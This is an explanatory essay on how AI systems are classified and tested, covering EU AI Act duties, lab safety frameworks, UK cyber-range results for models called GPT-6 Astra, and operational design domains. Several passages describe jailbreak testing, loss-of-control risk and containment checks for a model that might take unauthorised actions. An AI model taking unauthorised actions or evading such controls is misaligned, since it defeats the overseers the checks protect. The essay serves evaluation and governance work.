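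A developer may not have to build a different model for each of these classes. The survey cites Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation, because the documents cost little compared with the model. It contrasts this with Iradukunda's earlier argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so changing them for each market would be expensive. Both can be right about different duties, since a developer can easily publish a report in only one place, but if European rules lead it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model during training, users in California and South Korea will get the safer model too.

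## How does a system's class decide what is tested?

A system's class determines what evidence its provider has to produce. The maker of a job-application screener must show that the screener works properly for hiring. The developer of a frontier assistant must find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators have far more experience with the first kind of test than with the second.

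### Testing a narrow system

To test a transcription model, an evaluator plays it recordings that its developer did not use in training, and compares the results with transcripts that people have checked. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a model transcribes a 1,000-word recording and gets 30 words wrong, leaves out 10 and adds 10, its error rate is 5%. Another evaluator with the same recordings should get the same figure.

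Wang and colleagues identify three advantages of tests like this. The tests are *targeted*, because the developer built the system for one task and the evaluator can measure performance on that task. They are *well-scoped*, because the evaluator knows what inputs the system will receive. They are *reproducible*, because other evaluators can repeat them with the same data and measures.

Evaluators can test for some harms by comparing outcomes between groups. If a hiring system shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

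Even narrow systems have these advantages only partly. An employer knows how the people it hired performed but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot check a hiring model's scores for most applicants. A transcription model with a 5% error rate on podcasts might do much worse in an echoing courtroom.

### Do the advantages disappear for general models?

Wang and colleagues argue that all three advantages weaken when a model has no particular task. A language model learns to predict the next word, but users want contracts, code or advice, so its training objective is not a useful target for evaluators. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't much resemble people's real work. They also cannot list the possible inputs, because users can type anything. Results are hard to reproduce too, since a different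 prompt or some fine-tuning can change how the same model handles what seems to be the same task.

Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator who tests a model alone misses the people and institutions around it, a mistake they call the "framing trap". Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that such an assessment leaves out how customers deploy the model and how users interact with it.

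Current practice suggests that the argument is only partly right. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models on 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The institute also uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. A range has a clear goal and a fixed environment, and evaluators can reset it and try again. Evaluators who choose one hazard area and build a task for it recover much of what they lose when they try to test a model in general.

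The results still vary between runs, so evaluators can reproduce a success rate only if they do enough runs. The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. With five attempts, the chance of seeing no success would still have been 17%.

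Scope is harder to infer, because a model that fails on one network might succeed on another or with better tools. Such tests also provide almost no evidence about ordinary use, such as whether an assistant treats job applicants fairly. The argument by Wang and colleagues holds almost completely on that question.

### What the EU requires of each class

For high-risk systems, the AI Act ties the tests to the intended purpose. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit that purpose. The maker of the screener, for example, might set a minimum ratio between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and a maximum share of qualified applicants that the tool may reject. The provider must also examine its data for bias, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

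For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider assesses its own compliance. Independent bodies mainly check AI in regulated products and some biometric systems.

A model with systemic risk has no single purpose to test against. Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

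A frontier assistant may need both sets of tests, which overlap very little. A developer could test thoroughly whether its assistant helps with weapons and still not know whether it ranks CVs fairly. The protein-design model probably needs neither set, so the Act would not require anyone to test it for biological danger.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not list the risks to test for. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre lists the four risks that providers must always assess under the Code:

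- *Cyber offence* is help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks* arise when a model makes such attacks or accidents easier.
- *Harmful manipulation* is targeted distortion of people's behaviour on a large scale, particularly over long conversations.
- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer oversee or control an autonomous model.

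These are hazard areas, and each needs its own tests and specialists. The available tests vary in quality. The Joint Research Centre considers cybersecurity testing quite mature and manipulation testing still at an early stage. It cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but cautions that many cover only very specific problems and that many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

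Because thorough safety tests are expensive, the study proposes running them only on models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk domains. But it also points out that a model behind the frontier might still help with a cyberattack. If that model scored below the threshold and its provider declared no high-risk use, nobody would run the test that could reveal the danger.

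### How laboratories classify their own models

The Code also expects providers to adopt a safety framework, and the largest laboratories already had one. These frameworks classify a model separately in each hazard area. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

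Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework take a similar approach but cover different areas. This is how the three documents compared in late 2025:

| Hazard area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | Threshold | Under watch, no formal threshold | Threshold |
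| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | Threshold |

The companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's High, Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are defined differently, so a reader cannot rank models from different companies by comparing the labels. A very manipulative model would have crossed a threshold only at Google DeepMind, but all three companies have to assess manipulation because they have signed the Code.

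A weakness of self-classification is that the company that sets the threshold also profits from releasing the model. But the company knows the model best and can test it during training, when an outside evaluator may not know it exists.

### Why biology and cyberattack can have different ratings

A model can reach a higher level in one hazard area than in another because the thresholds describe different achievements. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while its Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns attacks that need no human guidance. A model might explain laboratory methods well but stop following its plan halfway through a long attack. Another might find software flaws very well, because it can run code and learn from each failure, but have learned little virology because its developer removed that material from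 the training data.

For about half a year, OpenAI's most capable models had a higher rating for biology than for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching High in biology in June 2025. The company released the first model it treated as High in biology that July. It released the first one it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

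Separate ratings let a company put safeguards where the danger is. During those months, OpenAI had reason to block many questions about pathogens without restricting security work as strictly.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at all levels of severity, without human intervention.
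- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it is safe, it makes sense for a company to act when it cannot rule out a danger, without waiting for proof.

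By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the answers might have leaked into its training data. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

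The rating also changed what OpenAI had to test. Besides measuring Astra's abilities, the company had to check that its safeguards could stop malicious users and that it could contain the model if the model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports that in one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The British cyber-range result

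On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave outside evidence on the rating. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range so far, and unlike The Last Ones it has no deliberately planted way in. According to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

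| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, which is enough to show that the success was not a fluke. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row in only about one in 20 such experiments, so Astra's true rate is probably higher.

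The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not represent public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. In a real company, someone might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

Constantin reports that the institute saw the results as supporting OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The range mainly tests OpenAI's second condition, because the models had to plan and complete a whole attack on a well-protected network. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which fits the requirement for new strategies. But OpenAI had already rated both models, so the British test did not determine their classification.

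The evidence on the first condition is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another evaluator's tests, some of them on real software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber suite, Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for an AI model.

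Given the expert tests and the British result, the Critical rating seems justified, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. It is fair to doubt the first condition, since a model with no Elite successes has not shown that it can break into many of the best-protected systems. The case for the rating would be stronger if the models repeated their success against active defenders.

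### Borrowing from self-driving cars

The makers of self-driving cars also cannot test their product in every situation, so they state an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. Evidence that the car is safe under those conditions does not justify using it on city streets or in snow.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending this idea to AI in general, including models with many uses. The proposal, written for the security company Trail of Bits, describes an AI system's operating conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could occur, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or age), and the organisation's assets. The assessment has four steps:

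1. Choose one intended use.
2. Go through the combinations of conditions and list what could go wrong, even where a risk seems unlikely.
3. Rate each hazard on four levels of severity and five of likelihood.
4. Add safeguards and rate the hazards again, until no undesirable risk remains.

Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer detection tool trained on too few images of darker skin. The tool may therefore miss cancers in some patients, a hazard Khlaaf rates as critical and probable. An assessor who considers each protected characteristic in turn should find this problem, which an average accuracy figure could hide.

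Khlaaf compares the method to aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. On this view, regulators should ask for evidence about each use before it begins, rather than wait for a way to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

### Can an assistant have an operational design domain?

The number of uses is a serious obstacle. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 application domains, eight main kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics. That gives 152 combinations (8 × 19) to consider for a screener with one domain and 2,584 for an assistant that works in all 17, even without the other two headings. Most would need little attention, but each domain also contains many uses. Law, for example, could mean drafting a will, researching a case or advising someone who faces deportation.

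Limits on use are also difficult to enforce. A car can detect heavy rain and hand control back to the driver, but an assistant would have to detect that a user who was polishing a job advertisement has started ranking the applicants. Developers can manage this for a few hazards. OpenAI, for example, initially restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, which is much like stating who may use a capability and for what. Doing the same for every use that could seriously affect someone would require far more monitoring and cause many more mistaken refusals.

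The idea works better for products that customers build on an assistant. A hospital that uses an assistant to summarise patients' records can specify the language, the types of record and the doctor who checks each summary. This again gives evaluators a clear task and a limited set of inputs, and the provider of the underlying model does not have to foresee every hospital's needs. The EU's rules for high-risk systems already work roughly this way, because they require tests that suit the system's intended purpose.

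This approach would give less protection to people who use an assistant directly for whatever comes up. Its developer could assess the most common and most consequential uses separately, and tell users which uses it has not assessed. Even then, the ratings would depend heavily on judgement, since Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard. Someone planning a cyberattack will also ignore any conditions the provider has stated, so developers of the most capable models still have to test what those models can do outside those conditions.
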